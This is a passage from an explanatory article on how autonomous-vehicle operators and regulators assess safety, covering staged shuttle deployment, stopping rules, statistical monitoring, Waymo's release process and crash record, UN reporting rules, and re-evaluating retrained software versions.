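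When the driver overrides the shuttle's software, the outcome often doesn't show which was right. If the driver braked and the shuttle passed safely, engineers still have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a safety monitor that can override the driving software. It also shows that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The operator should therefore record needless braking and missed braking separately.

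In the next stage, the software drives and a safety driver can take over. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles this way between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, too few to compare their injury or death rates with those of human drivers. Companies often report how rarely the safety driver has to intervene, but Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in interventions. Interventions may become rarer because the software has improved, but also because the roads are easier or the driver is less attentive.

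Then come the first shuttles without a safety driver at the controls. Suppose two of them, each with an attendant aboard, drive 100,000 kilometres in a year. At the forecast rate of two injury collisions per million kilometres, the operator expects 0.2. Before they start, it has to decide how many would make it stop the service:

| Stop after | Chance of stopping if the forecast is right | Chance of stopping if the true rate is ten times higher |
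|---|---|---|
| One injury collision | 18 percent | 86 percent |
| Two injury collisions | 2 percent | 59 percent |

The stricter rule is better at catching dangerous shuttles but will also stop nearly one good service in five. The operator might therefore suspend the service after one collision rather than cancel it, investigate, and resume only if an outside reviewer agrees. With a fleet this small, the operator can detect serious errors in the forecast but not modest ones.

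The operator has to fix the rule in advance, including what happens to the count after a collision. Suppose it aims for a million kilometres without an injury and restarts the count from zero after each one. Shuttles no safer than the average driver have only a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, but over 14 attempts they are more likely than not to succeed at least once.

After engineers repair a fault, they can restart the count, or they can keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. The second option is more conservative, according to an older result cited in a 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad. In one of the paper's examples, which uses a standard prior, software has to handle 4,602 demands in a row to support a certain claim. After one failure, the total rises to 9,229.

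Once a larger fleet is established, the operator can widen the operational design domain, such as by adding service after 10 p.m. or a second district. Adding them one at a time is best, because if both were added together, either could be the cause of a rise in collisions. Evidence from the old conditions still has some value in the new ones, but often not much. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain replace only about 120 in the new one, even though the new domain has fewer adverse scenarios.

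### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo uses a set of twelve criteria to decide whether a release is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, it applies the same analysis before safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and the introduction of new vehicles. Favarò and colleagues describe the criteria, which in outline are:

| Criterion | Question for the reviewers |
|---|---|
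| System safety | Have analysts identified hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and dealt with those above the risk target? |
| Cybersecurity | How easily could an attack succeed, and how much harm would it do? |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their checks, and how much risk does that leave? |
| Collision avoidance testing | When another road user creates a conflict, how does the system compare with a reference such as a model of an alert, sober driver? |
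| Predicted collision risk | How do predicted collision rates at each severity compare with human rates? |
| Impeded progress | How often will vehicles stop improperly, delay others or need recovery? |
| Rules of the road | Does the system follow traffic law often enough? |
| Vulnerable road users | How does it behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? |
| High severity | How does it perform where serious injury is likely, and how often do new situations of this kind turn up? |
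| Conservative severity estimates | Have engineers dealt with reported bugs, judging each by its worst plausible outcome? |
| Risk management | Has somebody reviewed and approved every risk that remains above "very low"? |
| Field safety | Can monitoring identify new risks in service and trigger a partial or complete suspension? |

Each method has an owner at the company, who reports on the release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets beforehand, then approves or refuses the release.

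The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage unevenly among cities. The cap limits exposure, much as the forecast period does for the invented mine, but the paper gives no formula relating the cap to the fleet's record.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, and one poor result seldom determines the board's decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. This flexibility is sensible, since a fixed formula could let eleven good scores outweigh a serious problem. But outsiders can't check the board's judgement, and everyone who runs the process, including its independent reviewers, works at Waymo.

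The list also can't ensure that reviewers consider the right conditions. The version Waymo published in June 2025 included impeded progress, but six months later the company's cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut.

### Experimenting on the public

Critics object that staged release is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to be involved when a shuttle uses their street. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although a safety driver was at the wheel. Staged release also asks people to accept uncertainty about how likely accidents are. Strigini (2023) observes that such uncertainty makes people uneasy, even if they accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents.

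The usual reply is that waiting for certainty also leads to deaths if driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock point out that crashes kill roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States, and that driverless cars are never drunk, distracted or tired. They conclude that no testing method will remove all the uncertainty, and call for regulations designed to change as the technology does.

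The reply depends on the cars being safer, which the stages are meant to test. It is also an argument for large fleets, since a small test fleet can prevent very few deaths and mainly provides information.

In the invented town, starting with two shuttles instead of twenty leaves human drivers to cover about 900,000 more kilometres a year. If the forecast is right, this would mean about one extra injury collision a year. If the true rate is ten times the forecast, the benefit of starting small depends on how quickly the operator reacts. If the operator learned of every injury immediately and stopped the shuttles after two injury collisions, either fleet would have about two, the large fleet within five weeks and the small one within a year. But if reports and investigations take three months, the large fleet will have about five more during the delay, and the small one will probably have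 none or one. Starting small is therefore most valuable where harm is discovered slowly, or where one fault could affect every vehicle on the same day.

This calculation doesn't resolve the complaint about consent. People on the pilot route bear the early risk, and much of the benefit goes to towns that get the shuttles later. The council could at least approve the stopping rule and require the operator to report every injury to it directly, so that the operator, which has the most to lose from stopping, isn't the only one keeping count of injuries.

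## Comparing forecasts with what happens in service

Once the shuttles are in full service, the hypothetical operator can compare its forecast of two injury collisions per million kilometres with the actual rate. But injury collisions are rare, so the operator also needs to track measures that would reveal a problem sooner.

### What each indicator tests

A safety performance indicator is only useful if somebody has written down which claim or assumption it tests. Schubert and colleagues describe work by Hawkins and others that starts from the safety case and derives what to monitor from its claims. For the shuttles, part of the list might look like this:

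| Claim or assumption in the safety case | Indicator, per million km | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|
| Two injury collisions per million km | Injury collisions | 5 |
| Late braking for one pedestrian in 250 | Late brakings in about 2,000 encounters | 14 |
| No shuttle drives into a closed road | Entries into closed roads | 1 |
| Shuttles pass 700 roadworks per million km | Roadworks passed | 1,000 |
| The operator hears of every injury | Injuries in hospital or police records but not in the operator's log | 1 |

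The thresholds are set for different reasons. The safety case allows no entries into closed roads, so a single one contradicts it. The operator has decided to reopen the forecast at 1,000 roadworks because the expected harm from them rises from 0.7 to 1.0 at that point. The thresholds for injuries and late brakings have to allow for chance variation.

Engineers need to choose the indicators early, because a vehicle can report only what its sensors and software interfaces can measure. Schubert and colleagues also advise asking the people who built each function how it fails, since an analysis that works down from the safety case may miss faults they know about.

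### Five collisions against a forecast of two

Suppose the shuttles have five injury collisions in their first million kilometres. If collisions are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k is

λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 2, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 collisions add up to 94.7 percent. If the forecast was right, the chance of five or more collisions was therefore 5.3 percent. The 5.3 percent is not the chance that the forecast was right.

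The operator could have chosen a different threshold:

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 2 | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 percent | 76 percent |
| 4 | 14 percent | 57 percent |
| 5 | 5.3 percent | 37 percent |
| 6 | 1.7 percent | 21 percent |

With the alarm set at five collisions, the operator would miss a doubling of the injury rate in nearly two years out of three. Lowering the threshold to three would catch most doublings but cause a false alarm about every third year. Only more driving can reduce both missed doublings and false alarms. Over five million kilometres, which would take the town's fleet five years to drive, an alarm set at 16 collisions would catch a doubled rate 84 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent.

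Five collisions are 4.3 times as likely if the true rate is 4 as if it is 2. An assessor who considered only these two rates, and initially gave the higher one a one in five chance, should now give it about one in two. That justifies an investigation and perhaps fewer shuttles in the meantime, even though the evidence is far from conclusive.

### Looking every week

An operator will want to check the injury count before a year has passed. But one who checks every week, and raises the alarm whenever the count so far has less than a 5 percent chance under the forecast, will get too many false alarms. A single collision in the first nine days would trigger an alarm, as would two in the first nine weeks. Each of these has nearly a 5 percent chance of happening even if the forecast is right, and the overall chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks.

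Repeating the test each year also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the forecast is right and the threshold stays at five, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 42 percent. Twenty independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per year, would produce at least one false alarm in about two years out of three.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One version, designed to detect a doubling from 2 to 4, works like this:

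1. Start with odds of 1.
2. Double the odds after each injury collision, because a collision is twice as likely at the higher rate.
3. Multiply the odds by 0.82 for every 100,000 kilometres driven. This is e^(−0.2), and it reflects the 0.2 extra collisions that the higher rate would produce over that distance.
4. Raise the alarm when the odds reach 20.

If the forecast is right, the chance of the odds ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the operator checks. Five collisions in the first 200,000 kilometres would raise the odds to 21 and set off the alarm within about ten weeks, whereas five collisions in a million kilometres would raise them only to 4.3.

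The test is slow for a small fleet. If the true rate is 4, it takes a little over four years on average to raise the alarm with twenty shuttles, but only about five months with two hundred. Good years also make it slower to detect a later fault. After three years with two collisions a year, the odds are down to 0.16, and collisions from a dangerous new fault would first have to bring them back up to 1. The operator can avoid this delay by resetting the odds to 1 whenever they fall below it. A false alarm will then come eventually, and the operator can only choose how long it takes on average.

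### Early signs and what they predict

Engineers distinguish leading measures, such as hard braking and near misses, from lagging ones, such as injuries. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research company TRL, proposes seven categories of event for automated vehicles. They range from collisions, through near-collisions and several kinds of critical incident, to broken road rules. It divides collisions into five levels of severity, the lowest of which is a light contact not reported to the police.

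Leading events are more frequent than the harm they precede, so a change in their rate shows sooner. The shuttles are forecast to brake late about 8 times in 2,000 encounters with pedestrians, and one late braking in ten is expected to injure somebody. Suppose the software brakes late twice as often as forecast. The expected number of late brakings rises to 16, and an alarm set at 14 has a 73 percent chance of sounding, with a false alarm rate of 3 percent. Expected injury collisions rise only from 2.0 to 2.8, and the injury alarm, set at five, has a 15 percent chance of sounding.

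This advantage is real only if late braking leads to injuries, and most of the evidence on such links comes from human drivers. *Do Elevated Gravitational-Force Events While Driving Predict Crashes and Near Crashes?* (Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers. Those who braked and turned sharply more often had more crashes and near crashes, with a correlation of 0.60. Because the outcome included near crashes, the study is a weaker test of whether sharp braking predicts injuries. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found that crashes and near crashes were strongly related, but that near crashes tended to understate how much a given risk factor increased the danger. The earlier estimates from extreme value analysis, which agreed with accident statistics, also came from ordinary traffic.

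The same relationship may not hold for machines. A shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, so its worst failures may leave no hard braking in the log. If engineers change the software to give passengers a smoother ride, hard braking will become rarer whether or not the shuttles are safer. And if the shuttles start braking hard for pedestrians they used to fail to detect, hard braking will become more common even though the service has improved.

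The operator should therefore measure how close each encounter came to a collision by reanalysing recordings after the drive, instead of relying on braking data alone. It also has to keep checking whether there is still one injury for every ten late brakings. One town has so few injuries a year that this would take many years, so operators would learn more by pooling their records.

### What the log must contain

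The log has to cover harmless encounters as well as failures. Each record needs the software version, the place and the conditions, so that the operator can compare similar cases. For important events, the operator should keep synchronised sensor data from before the event, the software's decision, and anything a passenger or remote supervisor did. The operator must also add what happened to the people involved, which it may only learn from a hospital weeks later.

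Such logs are feasible, at least for a trial. Salako and Muhammad describe an American field test of connected vehicles in which researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts later reviewed the recordings and added details such as weather, lighting and road layout.

In their August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad also quantify their warning, mentioned earlier, that leaving the type of failure out of a log can make even a cautious assessor too optimistic. Their safety monitor, which decides whether to override the driving software, can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. They compare a log that records which of these happened with one that records only that the monitor failed.

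The assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference. Before seeing the log, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and believes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. The monitor then makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough to make the assessor 95 percent confident that its failure rate is within a certain limit. It fails on the next decision. How many more correct decisions would restore that confidence?

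The comparison needs roughly 10¹⁰ decisions with the coarse log and about 10¹³ with the detailed one. A single vehicle making ten decisions a second would have to drive continuously for about 32 years to produce enough data for the coarse log, and about 32,000 years for the detailed one.

Knowing more leads to a stricter answer here because the method always assumes the worst case. If the assessor knows from the log that the failure was a missed danger, they have to consider that a good monitor might almost never miss one. A single miss would then be strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. The coarse calculation uses only the total failure rate, so it leaves out this possibility.

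If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor never makes one type of mistake, no number of correct decisions restores the confidence. If there are no failures, the two logs lead to the same result. Salako and Muhammad's figures are illustrative, and their main model treats decisions as independent, though successive decisions on a road rarely are. An assessor who has only a coarse log can still be properly cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the worst result.

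### Reporting under UN Regulation No. 185

The UN's new regulation on automated driving, still in its objection period, would make some of this record-keeping compulsory. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, describe three kinds of report:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Critical events | Promptly |
| Follow-up, where required | Within 30 days |
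| Safety performance data | Every year |

The events manufacturers must report include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operational design domain. A town's shuttle operator would therefore have to pass on what it learns to the manufacturer. The summary doesn't name the recipient of the reports, but it is presumably the authority that approves the vehicles, as under the EU's 2022 rules, published on EUR-Lex.

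Deciding which events are critical has been contentious. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, criticised a draft of a parallel UN text for using "medical attention" and towing as thresholds. It argued that somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that a car full of electronics may need a tow after a trivial bump. It also wanted to avoid reporting the same crash twice, since American rules already require crash reports.

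The industry has an interest in reporting less, but the bandage is a fair example. The shuttle operator's own definition, "needs medical treatment", has the same weakness. Recording the severity of every injury would fix this, because a regulator could later count only the serious ones. Raising the reporting threshold would discard the minor injuries, which are common enough to show a trend.

The way a crash is detected can also distort the record. In working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, two industry associations warned that a sudden-deceleration trigger is an unreliable sign of a crash on heavy vehicles, and too sensitive for storing months of data. SAE, an engineering society, proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how severe it is. That is sensible for a minor fault, but it would be wrong to wait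 for frequency data when a vehicle drives into a closed road.

The UN's guidance has filled some gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a progress note from the drafting group, the group had finished its guidance on report templates, safety performance indicators and what may be published. It was still working on examples and measures for vehicles that leave their operational design domain, and on how to turn service events into new test scenarios. A proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would list failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as an example of a reportable maintenance problem.

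### Waymo's crash record and its freeway suspension

Waymo has enough data for a much better test than the shuttles allowed. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo explain the method in an earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They took Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with the federal government, and counted them regardless of fault. For human drivers, they used police records and estimates of distance driven in the same areas. They left out freeways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised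 the human injury figures to allow for crashes not reported to the police.

Each adjustment is reasonable, but Waymo's own staff chose them, and the allowance for unreported crashes raises the estimated crash rate for human drivers. The comparison is also with average drivers, not careful ones, and Waymo's injury count is lower because some of its cars travel empty. However, Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo had far fewer crashes on a measure that doesn't depend on injuries. Waymo's advantage over the average driver is very unlikely to result from the adjustments, though its exact size is less certain.

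The record has two limits that matter more for future decisions. It is too short to compare deaths precisely, because human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles at the average American rate. It also combines many software versions. If the latest version drove 10 million of those miles and was twice as dangerous as the others, the overall reduction would fall only from 82 percent to 81.

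On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

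The good crash record is compatible with the suspension, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous the entry was. Freeway driving is also presumably a small part of the 270 million miles, since Waymo only began taking the public on freeways in late 2025. The average is therefore weak evidence of how the cars handle a freeway closure, where people may be working on foot close to fast traffic.

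California could act before anyone was injured, because a single car driving into a closed road disproves the claim that the cars respect closures. Several cars doing so suggests a shared fault more than bad luck. Barring the cars from freeways removed that risk but still allowed them on city streets, where most of the evidence in their favour comes from.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety. A recall shows that a company or regulator has found a safety defect, but a company that looks harder will find more of them. The time a known defect stays on the road is more informative, so a recall without a fix is more worrying than one with a fix.

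### Finding the cause of a miss

The shuttle operator now has to explain its five injury collisions. Two happened at roadworks, one at a junction and one when a pedestrian stepped out. In the fifth, the door closed on the strap of a passenger's bag and the shuttle moved off. The operator checks five possible causes:

| Possible cause | What to check | What the operator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Police, hospital and repair records | All five injuries are real, and none are missing |
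| Changed version | The software aboard at each collision | Version 1.0 every time |
| Wrong exposure | Encounters logged against encounters forecast | 2,100 roadworks instead of 700; the rest as forecast |
| Wrong conditional risk | Failures per encounter | Late braking for 9 of 2,050 pedestrians, close to the forecast |
| Missing scenario | Collisions that fit no row of the forecast | The bag strap |

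Checking the data and the version first makes sense, because mistakes there would invalidate the other comparisons. If version 1.1 had replaced 1.0 in October, the operator would have to compare each version with its own forecast, over the kilometres that version drove.

As calculated earlier, three times as many roadworks raise the expected number of injury collisions to 3.4. Four or more would happen in 44 percent of such years, so the four collisions in known scenarios are unremarkable. The forecast needs a new row for the bag strap, and the door probably needs a better sensor.

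If the shuttles had passed only 700 roadworks, the cause would be less clear. With 0.7 injuries expected, two or more would still happen by chance about one year in six. The operator would have to look at near misses at roadworks and replay the recordings in simulation to find out whether the software handles roadworks worse than the tests suggested.

People easily believe an explanation found after the event, particularly if they made the forecast. The forecast still failed, and the shuttles are still more dangerous than the town was told. The operator should therefore use its explanation to make a new prediction. If it fixes the door and reroutes the shuttles so that they pass only 700 roadworks next year, injury collisions should fall to about two.

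A fall in collisions the next year would, on its own, be only weak evidence that the new route had helped. If the true rate was two a year and the five collisions were bad luck, the number would probably fall even if the operator changed nothing. The number of roadworks passed and the near misses at each would be better evidence.

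## How much earlier evidence counts for a new software version

The operator fits a better door sensor, moves the route away from the roadworks and uses recordings from the first year to retrain the pedestrian detection software. These changes produce version 1.1, but the million kilometres of service experience all come from version 1.0. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how simulation differs from the road, advises developers not to assume that earlier evidence remains fully valid after a change or becomes worthless. The operator therefore has to assess each piece of evidence separately.

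### Listing the changes and tracing their effects

The list of changes has to cover more than program code. *Lifecycle, configuration management and supply chain*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists learned parameters, training data, sensor calibration and compiler versions among the items to track. A new compiler, for example, can alter how long a calculation takes even when the code is unchanged. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds changes outside the vehicle, such as a different cloud service, new kinds of user or a newly discovered hazard.

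In change-impact analysis, engineers then work out which claims and forecasts depend on each change. For version 1.1, the result might look like this:

| Change | What depends on it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New door sensor | Forecast of bag-strap injuries | Close the door on straps, sleeves and fingers |
| New compiler for the braking software | The half-second reaction time that the run-time monitor assumes | Measure the reaction time again |
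| New route | Exposures on every street it uses | Count the encounters again |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Every claim that relies on seeing people | Replay old scenarios and repeat the staged tests |

Evidence that depends on none of these changes keeps its value. The operator need not test the tyres again, for example.

Developers traditionally do this analysis by hand, according to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014). They check whether each item of evidence still supports its claim, whether the argument covers any new safety requirements, and whether its logic still holds. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, automate part of this. They tag the parts of the safety case and express each piece of evidence as a measured quantity or a logical formula, so that a query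 can highlight the evidence a change has invalidated. Their example is a camera-based emergency brake on a driverless factory vehicle. Such a query can find only recorded dependencies, so it will miss an unwritten assumption about grip or lighting.

### Why tracing is weak for a retrained network

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace an edited function to the parts of the program that use it and rerun only the tests for those parts. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing for robot software, points out that this relies on the effects of a change staying local, which they do not in autonomous systems. Retraining makes the problem worse. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that retraining involves no source code edit that an analysis tool could read, and that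 the change in behaviour doesn't appear in a dependency diagram.

A neural network stores what it has learned in parameters that it uses for many inputs. If the engineers add 500 pictures of children on scooters to the training data, training adjusts parameters that also help to detect a man with an umbrella. The detector may get better at detecting children on scooters but worse at detecting people with umbrellas, and no diagram would show how the two are connected.

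Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical networks diverge. This effect shrank quickly for disturbances introduced later in training, so adjusting a finished network is presumably less disruptive than training a new one from scratch.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks to classify small photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy and were almost identical in underlying quality, but they made different mistakes. About 36 percent classified one difficult picture correctly and 61 percent classified another correctly, and success on one was unrelated to success on the other. Retraining, even on the same data, can therefore replace some failures with others without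 changing average accuracy.

The networks were similar in quality only on pictures like those they had trained on. In a second experiment with 1,000 networks and a larger set of images, Jordan estimated the standard deviation in true accuracy between networks as 0.03 percentage points on familiar kinds of picture and 0.26 points on sketches. Both figures are small, and classifying photographs is much simpler than driving. But the retrained networks differed more on unfamiliar kinds of picture, and operators worry most about unusual conditions.

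A well-designed safety case can be easier to revise after the software is retrained. *The missing link* (2021) proposes one for detection software in which the claims follow from the task, so retraining directly affects only the claims about measured error rates. The developers still have to measure every error rate again on the same test data, because any of them may have changed, but the higher-level figures then update automatically.

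### Choosing which tests to repeat

When tests take little time and money, it is best to repeat them all. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs candidate software through every simulated collision scenario identified for an operational design domain before driverless operation starts there. A developer may have to choose which track tests and slow simulations to repeat.

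Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, measured what such a choice can miss. They simulated cruise control and lane keeping in seven vehicles and 22 driving scenarios. The original software passed all 224 tests, which took 59 hours. They then made five updates and repeated only some of the tests. If the seven vehicles had come about equally close to failing a scenario before the update, the researchers repeated it only with the vehicle that had come closest and assumed the others would get the same result.

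At its most selective, this method saved 26 to 30 percent of the testing time. It missed none of the failing tests for one of the five updates, and 4, 15, 18 and 68 percent of them for the other four. The update with the 68 percent miss rate made the lane-keeping software plan 7 steps ahead instead of 30. Evidently, how close each vehicle had come to failing with the old software was a poor guide to what it would do with the new version.

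The updates were deliberately drastic. One cut the available braking force to a tenth, and 46 of its 133 relevant tests failed. A subtler update would cause fewer failures, so a reduced set of tests might miss them all. But a single failure is enough to hold back a release. When Bombarda and colleagues ran the tests starting with those that had come closest to failing, they found the first failure after three tests on average, compared with about five in random order. For an update that shortened the following distance, however, this order took nine tests, compared with about three in random order.

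Testers can also look for situations in which the two versions behave differently. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) takes a scenario, such as a pedestrian in clear weather, and reduces the visibility. A car should slow down when visibility drops, so testers can check both versions against that rule without knowing the ideal speed. The method searches for the combination of scenario and weather change that produces the largest difference in how far the two versions break the rule.

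### Replaying old scenarios with both versions

An operator can run the old and new versions on the same recording from the road. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes this for a traffic-light detector. The new detector processes the recorded images, and the tester compares its output with the old detector's. If one reports red and the other green, at least one of them is wrong.

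The invented operator replays 100,000 recorded encounters with the complete driving software. It counts a failure whenever the shuttle hits something or comes dangerously close. Version 1.0 fails 100 times and version 1.1 fails 80 times. The totals conceal the following results:

| | Version 1.1 passes | Version 1.1 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 passes | 99,870 | 30 | 99,900 |
| Version 1.0 fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
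| Total | 99,920 | 80 | 100,000 |

Version 1.1 repairs 50 failures and introduces 30 new ones. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only these 80 scenarios, because the other 99,920 had the same result with both versions. If the versions were equally good, each of the 80 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5

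If the two versions were equally good, a statistic of 5 or more would occur about 2.5 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.025). The operator therefore has fairly good evidence that version 1.1 fails less often on encounters like these. If the operator had tested the two versions on separate sets of 100,000 encounters and found the same totals, p would have been about 0.14, because one set might have been harder than the other.

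The result can still mislead if all 50 repaired failures happened at one junction, because they are then closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. Small differences in timing can also change a scenario's result, so the operator should replay version 1.0 against itself to see how many results change by chance. Once version 1.1 brakes earlier than version 1.0 did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, so from that point the other road users must be simulated and able to react.

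The engineers must also keep the replayed encounters out of the training data, or they will be testing version 1.1 on encounters it was trained on. A less obvious way to bias the test is to train many networks and release the one with the best replay score. Jordan examined this kind of choice by splitting a set of test pictures in two. The top quarter of networks on the first half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second half, and the best network on the first half did no better than average on the second. The operator should therefore keep some encounters back until it has chosen a candidate, then test the candidate on them.

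### When a better average is not good enough

The operator now has to look at the 30 new failures. The 50 repaired failures might have been mostly scrapes at walking pace, with one in 50 likely to injure somebody. The new ones might involve children near the school, with one in ten likely to injure somebody. Version 1.1 would then prevent one injury and cause three, so it would be more dangerous despite having fewer failures.

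New failures can also be harder to manage than old ones of the same severity. After a year, the remote supervisors know where version 1.0 performs poorly and watch those places. They can't yet do this for version 1.1, because nobody knows where it will perform poorly.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses a small example to show why a developer should report new failures separately. Two updates change overall accuracy by the same amount, but one introduces new errors in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten. The second update must also have fixed more old errors, which offset the extra new ones in the overall accuracy.

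Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared the old and new versions in five updates of small language models from four model families. On a difficult multiple-choice test, four of the five updates raised accuracy, yet every new version missed 25 to 29 percent of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. Many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old versions scored only about 28 to 42 percent. On school arithmetic, which most of the models could already do fairly well, this share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

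Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign of the new errors, such as low confidence in the new version's answer. No single sign worked for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest tenth of the questions back to the old version. Only one trial showed a clear overall gain, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. For the shuttles, this suggests the operator can't rely on the software's confidence to find its new failures and has to run the scenarios.

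Rejecting every update that introduces a new failure would be too strict. Jordan's networks made different mistakes even when only the random seed had changed, so hardly any retrained detector would pass, and the shuttles would keep running with known faults. A better rule might forbid new failures that could seriously injure somebody and limit the number of other new failures. The operator should set that rule before the replay. If version 1.1 breaks it, the engineers can fix the fault, or the operator can keep the shuttles away from the school until they do.

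### A new forecast

Version 1.1 needs its own forecast, which can start from the replay. In the replay, the new version failed 0.8 times as often as the old one, with a range of about 0.66 to 0.97 from chance alone. Multiplying a rate of two injury collisions per million kilometres by this ratio gives 1.6 per million kilometres, with a range of 1.3 to 1.9.

That calculation assumes that the replayed encounters match the mix on the new route and that the new failures are no more likely to injure people than the repaired ones. If the failures near the school are as dangerous as in the example above, the forecast should go up instead of down.

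Even if both assumptions hold, a cautious operator might leave the forecast at 2.0 and claim only that version 1.1 is no worse. The operator could hardly use service data to show that a forecast of 1.6 was wrong. Distinguishing a rate of 1.6 from 2.0, with an 80 percent chance of success and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would require all twenty shuttles to drive for about 70 years. Late brakings are a more practical check, and the operator must count them from zero for version 1.1.

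### Carrying clean miles from one version to the next

Replays are most useful for failures common enough to appear in recordings. Deaths are so rare that an assessor would also like to count the miles that earlier versions drove without one. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover two versions for this purpose.

Their example continues the one from the single-version case. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Before those miles, the assessor was 90 percent confident that it was at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor now wants 95 percent confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers, and must also state how likely they think the new version is to be no worse than the old one.

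Suppose that this confidence is 99 percent. In the worst case compatible with the assessor's beliefs, there are three possibilities:

| Possibility | Weight at the start | After 69 million clean miles with the old version | After 19 million more with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are 100 times safer than humans | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.881 |
| Both are just worse than humans | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
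| The old version is almost perfect, the new one just worse than humans | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Confidence that the new version is safe enough | 89 percent | 93.9 percent | 95 percent |

Each weight is the starting weight multiplied by the chance of the clean record under that possibility. The confidence in the bottom row is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. In general, for m clean miles with the old version and n with the new one,

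- both safe: (θ + φ − 1) × (1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ
- both too dangerous: (1 − θ) × (1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ
- only the new one too dangerous: (1 − φ) × (1 − q)ᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ

Here θ is the 90 percent confidence in the old version, and φ is the confidence that the new one is no worse. The target death rate per mile is ε, the rate for human drivers is p, and the rate for an almost perfect car is q, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

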